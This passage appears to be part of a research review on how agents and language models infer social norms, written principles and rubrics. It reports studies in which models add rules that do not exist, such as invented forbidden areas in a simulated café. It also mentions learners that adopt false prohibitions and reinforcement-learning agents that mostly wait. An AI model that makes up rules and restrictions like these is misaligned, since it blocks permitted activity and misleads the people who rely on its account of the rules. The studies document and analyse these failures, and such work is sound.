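*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) tests an agent that learns mostly by watching others. In the simulation, agents pick apples beside a river. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and one of three roles: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

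Each norm is either a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition forbids any of a set of actions when the result would meet a given condition. For example, an agent may not move onto a square that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, when the river is more than 30 percent dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Filling in these templates produced 68 candidate norms, 31 of them prohibitions and 37 obligations. Some are absurd, such as a ban on moving while facing north.

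A Markov game is a model in which several agents act in a shared environment, each with its own reward function. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan extend it to what they call a norm-augmented Markov game, in which each agent also has beliefs about which norms the others follow, and pays a cost for breaking norms that it believes in. For a history h of states and actions, the adjusted reward is

`R(h) - sum over all norms v of P(v) * C(v) * v(h)`

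Here R is the ordinary reward, P(v) is the probability the agent assigns to norm v, and C(v) is the penalty for breaking it. The last factor, v(h), is 1 if the agent has just broken the norm and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, an apple was worth 1 and the penalty for breaking a prohibition was also 1, so an agent gained nothing by taking a forbidden apple. The norms therefore act as penalties rather than hard constraints, and an agent would have gained by taking a forbidden apple worth 2. To simplify planning, the learner ignored each norm until its probability reached 0.95 and obeyed it from then on.

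The learner updates its beliefs after every action it sees:

`P(v | action) is proportional to P(action | v) * P(v)`

To find the probability of an action under a norm, the newcomer works out how the other agents would plan if that norm were in force. It assigns each possible action a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward the acting agent can expect after taking that action, including any penalty.

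In an invented example, an agent stands beside an apple in someone else's territory. Taking the apple is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0.5. With no norm, the agent walks past with a probability of exp(0.5)/(exp(0.5) + exp(1)), or about 38 percent. A ban with a penalty of 1 reduces the value of taking the apple to 0, which raises the probability of walking past to 62 percent. Each apple left alone multiplies the odds in favor of the ban by about 1.65. The learner gave every candidate norm an initial probability of 5 percent and accepted it at 95 percent, so the odds had to grow by a factor of 361, which takes 12 apples in this example.

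Each apple that someone takes cancels the evidence from one that someone leaves alone, so a few violations do not rule out a norm. With the same numbers, 18 washed cups and two dirty ones would be more than enough to establish the cup rule. But this calculation, like the earlier ones about constraints, depends on a good model of what others want. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the learner such a model and let it see everything that happened.

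A full calculation would have to consider every combination of the 68 candidate norms, about 300 billion billion in all. The learner instead updates each candidate separately, as if it were the only norm. This makes the problem manageable but causes some of the learner's mistakes.

### More observation, more false rules

In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations, and a learner joined them for 300 steps. The table shows the learner's average results over 13 runs. The last column is an estimate based on those averages.

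| Steps | Recall | Precision | False rules accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | About 1 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | About 4 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | About 8 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | About 9 |

The learner found most of the real norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare this with the millions of steps that earlier methods needed to learn habits from rewards and penalties. But as the learner's recall rose from 0.25 to 0.83, its precision fell from 0.47 to 0.32. By the end, only about four of the roughly 13 rules it had accepted were real.

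Precision fell further when the researchers reduced the number of real norms, reaching 0.06 with a single norm. The number of false rules hardly changed, with the same kind of estimate giving between 9 and 12 for each community with at least one norm. Most of the false rules therefore probably came from the environment and the list of candidates, and a learner in a community with few norms would find mainly false rules.

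Some false rules were prohibitions that the agents obeyed only by accident. For example, the learner often concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty. The agents never broke this rule because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty. The rule against climbing on the refrigerator has the same origin, since it also concerns a situation that never arises. If the orchard's cleaner were away and the river became very dirty, a newcomer that believed the rule against moving would stand still when the community most needed someone to clean.

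Other false rules overlapped with real ones. For example, a rule that a cleaner must clean the river when it is more than 30 percent dirty already covers a river that is 40 percent dirty, so a separate rule for 40 percent adds nothing. Because this learner updated each rule separately, it counted every cleaning in full as evidence for both.

This makes the precision figure harder to interpret. Six of the other candidates follow logically from the cleaner's obligation, and eight follow from the ban on taking apples in someone else's territory. A learner that accepted only the five real norms and these 14 consequences would have a precision of 5/19, or 0.26, which is worse than the actual learner's 0.32. Yet the redundant rules would only make its list longer, without forbidding or requiring anything that the community does not. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan do not report how many of the rules counted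 as false were redundant and how many were wrong. A filter like Daikon's, which leaves out properties that follow from others, could remove the redundant ones.

The learner also missed a real norm. The farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples, but often failed to catch up with the cleaner to do so. After 300 steps the learner gave this obligation an average probability of only 0.4. It often treated the farmer's failures as evidence that the norm did not exist, when the norm was just hard to fulfill. A better learner would have to recognize attempts to comply, because a farmer running after the cleaner with apples is good evidence of an obligation to pay, even if the farmer never delivers them.

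### Language models in an unfamiliar café

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments involve no sanctions, but in *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sanctions are the main evidence. The newcomer is a language model in a simulated public place, such as a café, where the other agents belong to three groups distinguished by shirt color. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and at each step it can move one square or wait.

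Each community has one hidden norm out of a library of 50. The researchers made the norms arbitrary so that a model can't simply recall them from its training data. They fall into four families:

- Access, such as leaving only through the left door.
- Procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination, such as forming a zigzag queue.
- Allocation, such as a separate seating area for each group.

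Breaking the norm is always physically possible, but the offender loses 20 points and is marked for one step with a red X that everyone can see. Reaching a goal earns 10 points, so a single violation cancels the reward for both goals.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, where at least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can learn from violations. At every step, the model outputs its current statement of the norm and its confidence in that statement. The researchers then freeze the final statement and test it in two phases. The first phase has three episodes in the same café with new starting positions and goals, and the second has three in a place with a different layout. In each test, the shortest route breaks the norm, so a newcomer can't comply by accident. The table gives the percentage of tests with joint success, which means reaching both goals without violating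 the norm.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, same layout | All, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Best human result per norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

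GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7 percent of tests when the researchers told it the norm and in 44.0 percent when it had to find the norm itself, so most of its failures came from learning the norm rather than from planning or obeying. The models' results differed little between the two layouts, which suggests that what they did learn was general enough to use elsewhere.

The human figure is less informative because Li and colleagues report only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms in the human test, so about four people attempted each norm on average. The aim was to check that people could solve the tasks, and an average person may have done much worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than the ones in the table, so the scores do not show what the best current systems can do.

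Li and colleagues also trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, with a separate network for each norm and a million steps of practice. The penalties mostly taught these networks to wait, which they did on about 55 percent of steps in the familiar café. Their joint success was 8.0 or 12.7 percent, depending on the design. Without penalties, they nearly always reached their goals there but usually broke the norm on the way. An agent can avoid sanctions by learning which of its own actions are penalized, but that doesn't give it a rule it could state or apply in another café.

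### The 173 counterexamples

The models' statements of the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although sanctions continued. They improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and almost not at all after others complied. Most human participants, by contrast, said they relied on watching others, either alone or together with their own experience.

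In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves in front of it, and none brought a penalty. The model revised its rule only at step 96, when its own move brought a penalty.

In NormGym every violation brings a sanction, so a single unpunished move would refute the rule. The model may not have had evidence that enforcement was perfect, but it should still have rejected the rule. Even if the community had punished only one violation in 20, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be about 1 in 7,000.

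Part of the difference between firsthand and secondhand evidence may come from how the researchers presented it. The prompt described the newcomer's own sanctions in words, while other agents' sanctions appeared as marks in the picture. The model's memory also covered only the last ten steps and up to five earlier sanctions. But at about three counterexamples per step, those ten steps alone would have contained around 30.

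A newcomer that relies on firsthand violations breaks each norm before learning it, which is a problem outside a simulation, where its mistakes affect real people. Engineers also break mined rules to see whether they matter, but they do so deliberately. Accidental violations may be tolerable when the norm is about queuing in a café, but they would be unacceptable when it is about handling medicines.

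### Rules that the models added

Models that found the norm often added rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol split each model's final statement into separate rules and compare them with the real norm. Claude Opus 5 invented 43 percent of its rules, and another 29 percent only repeated the task instructions, such as avoiding collisions. Thirty-four percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's own rules were at least partly correct. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a required exit route and several areas that agents must avoid.

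Claude Opus 5 nevertheless had the highest joint success. The score counts violations and missed goals, so avoiding a permitted area lowers a newcomer's score only if the newcomer needs to go there. A newcomer can therefore score well with an inaccurate list of rules. A monitor that used the same list would raise a false alarm whenever someone walked through an area wrongly listed as forbidden.

Models can also mistake other agents' personal habits for norms. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a debate where agents answer difficult exam questions and share their reasoning only with those who follow a norm. The 48 norms are again arbitrary, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." This is closer to many human sanctions than a red X is,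 because people often show disapproval through silence or exclusion without explaining what was wrong.

The researchers then gave individual agents in the group quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the norm, and the models that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. In one example, the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the model's written description also required a second symbol and two words, all of which were only quirks. Comparing agents could have corrected this, because a word is not required if one agent never uses it and the others still share their reasoning with that agent.

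Copying is sometimes reasonable for a newcomer who doesn't yet know which behavior matters. Young children also copy unnecessary actions, partly because they take them to be norms, but research has found that preschoolers do so less when copying has a downside. To test whether models would become similarly selective, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's answers to 200 words and gave the other agents quirks that took many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Most models did not become more selective. The strongest model's accuracy on the questions and compliance with the norm both fell by more than half.

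Li and colleagues found much less of this copying. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had always followed successfully and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it interpreted the agents' habitual pauses as a rule about queueing and giving way. The two results are compatible because a red X shows exactly which move was wrong, while a refusal to answer could refer to anything in a long message. Li and colleagues also chose norms that the model already learned well. The difference suggests that clear sanctions matter a great deal, although the two groups tested different models on different tasks.

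### Training helped only a little

Li and colleagues tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by training it on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. They compared four training exercises, and the table shows the model's joint success in the café after each one.

| Training exercise | Joint success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a permissible action | 2.0% |
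| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge other agents' moves | 13.7% |

The best result amounts to seven successes in 51 episodes, three for each of 17 norms. The model had learned the exercises fairly well. For example, its accuracy in judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4 to 79.9 percent for norms outside its training set. But it did not use this ability when it had to discover a norm, and its stated beliefs barely changed after it watched others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small model, and a larger one might benefit more from the same training.

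### Too much from compliance, or too little

The Bayesian learner and the language models made nearly opposite mistakes, though both ended up with lists in which most rules were false or irrelevant. The Bayesian learner drew conclusions too readily from compliance, including compliance with rules that nobody had any occasion to break, while the language models mostly ignored compliance, even when it refuted rules they had inferred. The Bayesian learner needs to account for whether agents ever had the opportunity and a reason to break a rule, and whether another rule already explains their behavior. The language models need to test their rules against what others do without being punished.

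The Bayesian learner also had an easier problem in one respect, because all five real norms were on its list of 68. Its recall of 0.83 would have been lower if the templates had left some of them out. The language models had no list and could propose any rule they could express, which is more realistic but makes it easier to invent rules.

The two methods could be combined by having a language model propose rules and an ordinary program check each one against the complete record, as Daikon does with its candidates. Such a program would have rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's rule about distance as soon as it reached the first unpunished move. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest a related combination, in which a language model sets the initial probabilities of the candidate rules or translates written norms into formal ones. A rule against moving while facing north could then start with a probability far below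 5 percent. This would make sensible norms easier to learn but arbitrary ones like NormGym's harder, because those would also start with very low probabilities. Neither combination would eliminate the imaginary forbidden areas that nobody happened to walk through.

### Late rebukes, disagreement and change

Both simulations make learning easier than it would be among people. NormGym's sanctions are immediate, public and always correct. In an office, the reaction to a dirty cup may be a note on the refrigerator the next morning, addressed to nobody. If ten people used the kitchen the day before and each did 20 things there, the note could refer to any of 200 actions. Some rebukes are also mistaken, and a learner that trusted every rebuke would infer false norms. A learner that expects errors needs more evidence for each norm, and norms that people rarely break provide little evidence.

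The residents of both communities also agree completely. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experienced agents are certain of the same five norms, and NormGym's sanctions all follow from a single definition. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of groups of language models, treats a norm as a combination of shared behavior and shared expectations. In a real group, the expectations may differ. Suppose half of an office minds unwashed cups and the other half doesn't. Then there is no correct list of norms to compare a learner's rules with, so precision and recall have no definite value. A useful learner would report the disagreement, including who objects to what, instead of deciding whether the norm exists.

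The norms in both tests stay fixed, and a learner that does well in them may adapt slowly when norms change. In the apple example, suppose the community abolishes the ban after the learner has seen agents leave 100 apples alone. The learner would have to see agents take 89 apples before its confidence fell below 95 percent and it stopped obeying. Giving less weight to older observations would speed this up, but the learner would also forget norms about rare events, such as what to do when the fire alarm goes off. Alcaraz's review includes several methods that adjust to changing norms without starting again.

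Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran two further experiments in which norms could change, but did not measure precision in them. In one, older agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because each applied to a single role and a young agent had only one older agent in that role to watch.

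In the other experiment, three agents started with no norms at all. They tried out possible norms, watched one another and gradually agreed on some. Many of these served no purpose, such as a rule against moving while facing east. That rule was false at first, but once all three agents believed and obeyed it, a fourth agent who joined them and inferred the rule would have been right.

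## Written principles extracted from human judgments by language models

In NormGym, language models described norms in their own words after seeing which moves brought penalties. Language models can also write principles that explain people's judgments, such as which of two chatbot answers is better. Principles in ordinary language don't have to fit a template, and people can read them without learning a formal notation. But they must be interpreted, which these methods use a language model to do, whereas checking a temporal-logic formula against a trace has the same result whichever program does it.

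Developers collect many such judgments, usually to train a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried instead to compress them into a short list of principles, or constitution. In ordinary constitutional AI, people write the principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. The inverse problem is to start from the judgments and find at most n principles that lead a language model to make as many of the same choices as possible.

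### From choices to a constitution

The search starts by giving a language model a single pair of answers and the choice a person made between them. The model generates rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice, such as "Select the response that is concise and to the point." The method uses two prompts, one of them for rules that pick out bad answers, because a single prompt did not reliably produce both favorable and unfavorable explanations.

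Many proposals mean nearly the same thing, so a program groups them by meaning and keeps one from each group at random. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and records which answer the principle favors, or that the principle doesn't apply. The program discards principles that apply to less than 10 percent of the pairs. It ranks the others by the number of human choices they match minus the number they contradict, and keeps the top few, usually five.

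As with mined program rules, some worthless candidate principles will pass the test by luck, but testing is still essential. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing and filtering in one experiment, agreement with the original choices fell from 66 to 41 percent.

### How well the principles reproduce the choices

Their main test with human data used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. They also repeated the experiment with every label reversed, so that the rejected answer counted as the chosen one. The table gives the share of test choices each judge matched, averaged over six runs for GPT-4o.

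| Judge | Original choices | Reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the extracted principles | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o without principles | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o without principles, verdicts inverted | 28.0% | 72.3% |
| Small reward model, as released | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| Same reward model, tuned on the training choices | 69.2% | 38.5% |

On the original choices, the principles made GPT-4o worse by fewer than three of the 65 choices. GPT-4o already shares most of these preferences, so Findeis and colleagues had not expected an improvement, and we can't tell how much of the 68.5 percent is due to the principles.

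The results with reversed labels show that the principles can move a model far from its own preferences, but not that each principle captures a separate reason. Inverting GPT-4o's verdicts matched 72.3 percent of the reversed choices without any principles, so a judge could match that many knowing only that people supposedly preferred the worse answer. One extracted list made this preference fairly clear by including "incorrect or nonsensical logic". Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few such principles may lead the model to adopt an "opposite persona", even in cases the principles don't cover.

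GPT-4o with principles also outperformed the tuned reward model in a larger test with reversed labels. With 324 pairs for training and 324 for testing, it matched 61.5 percent of the choices, while the reward model matched 50.0 percent. The training set was small for a reward model, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that one trained on much more data might do better.

In three smaller experiments, the researchers tested the principles on the same choices that had produced them. In one, they made up 30 pairs from known preferences, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The principles raised agreement from 38 to 87 percent. In another, they extracted personal constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, from 9 and 12 choices. One user's list included a preference for answers that give context about the word "plagiarism". The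 prompt had asked for specific rules, but this one is too narrow to be useful for almost any other question.

The researchers also used PRISM, a collection of judgments about conversations on values and controversial topics, to compare two groups of people born in different regions. For 30 choices by one group, the principles raised agreement from 58 to 77 percent and suggested that the group liked concise answers. The other group's principles often suggested a preference for more detail. Neither group's principles worked well for the other group.

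### Rubrics compared with trained reward models

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared written criteria with stronger reward models on separate benchmarks. A language model wrote a rubric, or scoring guide, for each pair of answers. If the rubric failed to pick the answer people preferred, the model revised it, up to ten times. A program then selected a varied set of rubrics and stopped when further ones added little. After 70 pairs, the process had produced about 60 rubrics, which a language model organized under five headings.

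The table shows each judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of how well judges pick the better answer, and its average accuracy over four such benchmarks. The first three rows use the language model Qwen3-8B as the judge.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| No written criteria | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI principles | 79.7% | 84.5% |
| Rubrics from 70 pairs | 80.9% | 84.6% |
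| Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 90.9% |

The rubrics beat the reward model built on the same language model, but the strongest reward model in the comparison did considerably better than both. Xie and colleagues emphasize that they used only 70 pairs, compared with the 26 million used for the weaker reward model. But Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 percent with no rubrics at all, so most of the ability to judge came from its earlier training. The method also takes more computation per comparison, because it relies on repeated judgments, such as a vote over five. Written criteria can evidently compete with some learned rewards on new data when a capable language model applies them.

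A rubric that explains the choice it came from can still mislead a judge on other choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) discards or revises rubrics that fail to recover the original choice, but calls this check only a "weak safeguard". *C2* (2026) found that rubrics a reward model wrote for itself lowered its accuracy, and addressed the problem by training models on both helpful and misleading rubrics.

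Fixed criteria can also become outdated as the system being trained changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore extracts new criteria during training by comparing the system's latest answers. This method improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. It might also help with agents that find loopholes in a list of norms.

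### Constraints in words for agents

Principles for comparing answers don't tell an agent what it must avoid while pursuing a goal. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes to learn such constraints from text demonstrations. The framework would translate a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" into a cost C for each action. The agent would then maximize its expected total reward subject to

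`expected total cost <= H`

where later costs count for less and H is a limit that the designer sets. Unless H is zero, this allows some violations as long as they are rare or minor enough on average.

The researchers tested very little of this. Their experiment used a five-by-five grid with a reward set in advance, and the program learned a table of violation probabilities rather than sentences. Violations fell, but the agent succeeded in only about 20 percent of its attempts. A version with DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations and the same success rate. An agent that rarely reaches its goal may have few occasions to break a rule, so even the lack of violations is weak evidence. The experiment did not show that a program can learn a written constraint from text and make an agent follow it.

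*Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) describes a method for personalizing robots in which the learned constraint is a piece of text. A language model rewrites the text based on the robot's history with a user, then judges whether a proposed plan satisfies it. People can read the constraint, but its effect still depends on the model's judgment in each case.

### The same words, different verdicts

A list of principles doesn't determine a choice when the principles conflict. Suppose a list favors detailed, short and polite answers. Answer A is more detailed, while answer B is shorter and more polite. A majority vote among the principles picks B, but a judge that gives priority to detail picks A. A language model applying the list weighs the principles in some way that the list does not specify.

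In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of applying the same principles, a language-model judge and a majority vote, using six language models and three collections of human choices. The two methods made the same choice only 73.4 percent of the time. On new data, the judge matched 64.5 percent of people's choices and the majority vote 60.7 percent. The majority vote had matched 69.5 percent of the training choices, so nearly nine points of its apparent accuracy came from overfitting.

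Clifford and colleagues narrowed the gap between the judge and the majority vote by discarding weak principles early and having a model rewrite mediocre ones based on where they failed. The judge then matched 65.5 percent of new choices, and the majority vote matched 64.6 percent. This is encouraging because anyone can recompute a majority vote. *Support Vector Rubrics* takes an intermediate approach, learning a numerical score from written rubrics and showing how much each rubric contributed.

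The votes still come from a language model, however. When two different models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favored only 72 to 73 percent of the time, where random guessing would give 50 percent. The same model, run twice, agreed with itself only 80.5 percent of the time. Rewriting the principles hardly changed the agreement between models.

Agreement among judges depends heavily on how concrete the question is. Researchers often measure it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when several judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), kappa was about 0.98 when three models judged whether a system had refused a task, and 0.75 to 0.80 when they judged whether it had added a warning. The models could not consistently decide whether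 the system had sanitized the text, so the researchers dropped that measure.

Broad principles produce much more disagreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models, and their agreement was only 0.42, measured by kappa. Most disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles rather than carelessness. In one case, the three models disagreed about whether deliberately giving only part of the information violates a principle about being factual.

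Many of the models in these comparisons are small or outdated, and newer ones may be more consistent. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), GPT-6 Astra agreed with 95.5 percent of another judge's labels for 4,590 replies. But those labels were narrow, and each came with a reference statement for comparison. A better model also can't determine what a vague principle means if people haven't decided that.

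The choice of judge can change a reported violation rate considerably. When *BMMS* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 40 cases against strict constraints, three judges found 14, 9 and 17 violations. The judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so their judgments may be good enough for comparing systems. These judgments are less suitable for deciding whether a particular employee or AI agent broke a rule.

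Formal rules also need interpretation, but this happens before a program checks them. For the cup rule, somebody must first decide whether a quick rinse counts as `wash_cup`. Every rinse then gets the same verdict, just as a program check written by a language model gives the same result whenever it runs on the same data. A language model given the written rule "wash your cup" may instead classify each rinse separately. This flexibility helps with exceptions such as a broken tap, but people can't predict the verdicts from the text alone.

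### Several lists can fit the same choices

If longer answers are usually more detailed, the principles "prefer detail" and "prefer length" will predict nearly the same choices. Findeis and colleagues point out that quite different constitutions can fit a dataset equally well, and that a good fit does not show that anyone used the principles. Clifford and colleagues also found that different models extracted different principles from the same data with similar accuracy.

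An example from AlpacaEval shows that a single list can be misleading. A preference for answers with "redundant information" came first in both the best-performing list and the median one. Findeis and colleagues think the annotators probably did not follow this principle consciously, but that its support in the data may justify a closer look. In a separate test on all 648 pairs, a smaller model classified an almost identically worded principle as relevant to only about 47 pairs, and the principle predicted fewer than half of the choices in those pairs. The original result may have been due to chance in the 65 training pairs, or the two models may have applied the word "redundant" differently.

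Researchers can distinguish between competing principles by writing pairs of answers for which the principles predict different choices, such as a long answer with little content and a short one full of detail. This resembles breaking a mined rule on purpose, but it harms nobody because people only have to read two texts. The test shows which principle better predicts the new choices, although a third principle could still explain both the original and the new choices.

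### From preferred answers to norms

A choice between two texts is limited evidence about norms, because people must pick one even if both are fine or both are unacceptable. A principle such as "prefer the more concise answer" therefore sets no limit that an answer could violate, and someone who gives a long answer has usually done nothing wrong. Similarly, people in the office kitchen might all prefer coffee from a clean machine without thinking that anyone has a duty to clean it.

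Some datasets of human choices come closer to capturing norms. Findeis and colleagues also extracted principles from data in which people had picked the less harmful of two responses to provocative requests, and every resulting list included principles against promoting illegal actions. But the less harmful response can still be harmful, and people judging written responses face none of the effort, temptation or social pressure that affects conduct in daily life.

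Principles that predict judgments can also differ from principles that people endorse. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, studied this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose movies. A program described each person's choices in terms of ten named qualities, such as privacy or respect for tradition in the dilemmas. After each of 20 choices, some participants could accept or reject what the program had inferred about them. For the dilemmas, this feedback improved predictions of unseen choices by 4.5 percentage points. For the movies, it did not improve predictions, but participants clearly preferred the summaries that used their feedback.

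People can thus prefer one description of themselves over another that predicts their choices at least as well. They can also reject a description that does predict their choices, as when annotators favor long answers but would not accept length as a standard of quality. A system that follows the predictive principle would reproduce this kind of bias, while one that follows the principle people endorse might depart from what they choose.

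Even endorsement in this study concerned a person's own preferences, whereas a norm in Hart's sense is a standard that applies to everyone. To find norms, researchers would have to ask whether an action is unacceptable and whether it would still be wrong for someone with different preferences.

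## Whether people can read and check the rules

Asking people which norms they endorse only works if they understand the norms in question. The case for explicit rules depends on this too, since Zhi-Xuan wanted communities to inspect and contest what an AI system has learned. People who call a rule readable may mean any of four abilities. For the cup rule, `G(use_cup -> F wash_cup)`, they are:

- Understanding the wording: a reader can explain in English what the formula requires.
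- Predicting the verdict on a case: a reader can work out that someone who uses two cups and washes one at the end has complied.
- Judging whether the rule is right: a reader notices that it makes no exception for days when the water is off.
- Noticing that a rule is missing: a reader sees that the list contains nothing about a colleague's labeled bottle.

Someone can have the first two abilities without the others, because the others require knowledge about the water and the bottle that the formula doesn't contain.

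### Wording and verdicts

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people with some training understand linear temporal logic. They drew their questions from a first round with 90 university students, then tested 57 students, 29 researchers who mostly worked on formal methods, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The table gives the share of wrong answers, except for the last task, where it gives the share of answers in which Greenman and colleagues identified a misreading.

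| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

These error rates are high, given that the formulas were short and the students had just studied the subject. "Until" caused many of the errors. The formula `x U y` requires y to happen at some point, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 overlooked this when they translated formulas into English. The milk rule in the office kitchen, `(not pour_milk) U pour_coffee`, is easy to misread in the same way. Someone who comes in for a glass of water and never pours coffee breaks the rule, even though it seems only to ban pouring milk before coffee.

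Many participants also read formulas without the G ("always") as if they applied throughout. Without the G, the cup rule would apply only to the first moment of a visit. When participants wrote formulas themselves, their most common error was leaving out "always".

Errors in writing formulas matter because people who want to correct a rule may have to write a new one. When Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, one researcher wrote the equivalent of `F(red and X G(not red))`. That formula also permits a light that flashes ten times before it goes off for good. Someone adding an exception to the cup rule could also excuse more than they meant to.

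### Approving rules that are wrong

Staats and colleagues tested whether people can tell correct rules from incorrect ones. They gave 30 students in South Korea likely invariants that Daikon had inferred from test runs of three small Java classes: a stack, a matrix and a polynomial function. Each student studied one class, wrote five invariants for it, and then marked Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect on a printout. The students could assume that the program was right, so they had to decide only whether each property would hold in every possible run, and did not have to guess what the programmer had intended.

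The table gives the average results. The last two columns are calculated from those averages and the number of properties of each kind.

| Class and students | Errors on correct properties | Errors on incorrect properties | Right answers overall | Right answers from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, graduates | 9.1% | 44.5% | 78% | 65% |
| Stack, undergraduates | 25.5% | 58.6% | 63% | 65% |
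| Matrix, graduates | 24.1% | 26.1% | 76% | 82% |
| Matrix, undergraduates | 31.0% | 39.9% | 67% | 80% |
| Polynomial, graduates | 28.6% | 53.9% | 66% | 79% |
| Polynomial, undergraduates | 31.7% | 45.3% | 66% | 83% |

On average, students misjudged between 9.1 and 31.7 percent of the correct properties and between 26.1 and 58.6 percent of the incorrect ones. The paper's introduction gives 39.8 percent as the upper figure for correct properties, which does not match its results. In five of the six groups, students would have given more right answers by accepting every property. The figures appear to count unanswered properties as errors, so they may somewhat overstate how often students misjudged properties.

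Accepting every rule removes no false ones, so a review should be judged by how much it improves the list. Daikon's list for the stack had 55 correct and 30 incorrect properties. If the undergraduates had discarded only the properties they rejected, an average student would have kept about 41 correct properties and 18 incorrect ones. Precision would have risen from 65 to 70 percent, but a quarter of the correct properties would have been lost.

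The length of the list alone made it hard to check. The stack class has 35 statements, but Daikon produced 85 properties for it. The undergraduates had 35 minutes for the task, or about 25 seconds per property. Someone checking the 124 driving rules that FLoRA learned would have a longer list and need to imagine traffic instead of reading a page of code.

Staats and colleagues found that grades, years of programming, the students' confidence and the complexity of a property had at most a weak relationship with accuracy, and none of these relationships was consistent across the two universities. The properties that nearly everyone misjudged concerned unusual situations. For example, the stack has a method that returns the top item, or null if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that a null result always means an empty stack. This is false, because a program can put a null on the stack, but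 it is the natural reading of the code. To reject the property, a student had to think of a case that nothing on the page suggested. People checking the cup rule would also have to think of the broken tap themselves.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found a similar tendency to approve. They showed 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, a game of capture the flag on a grid. A specification in signal temporal logic, which can express limits on quantities such as position and time, restricted how the blue team could move. Participants had to decide whether the specification guaranteed a win, allowed a losing plan, or could not be obeyed at all.

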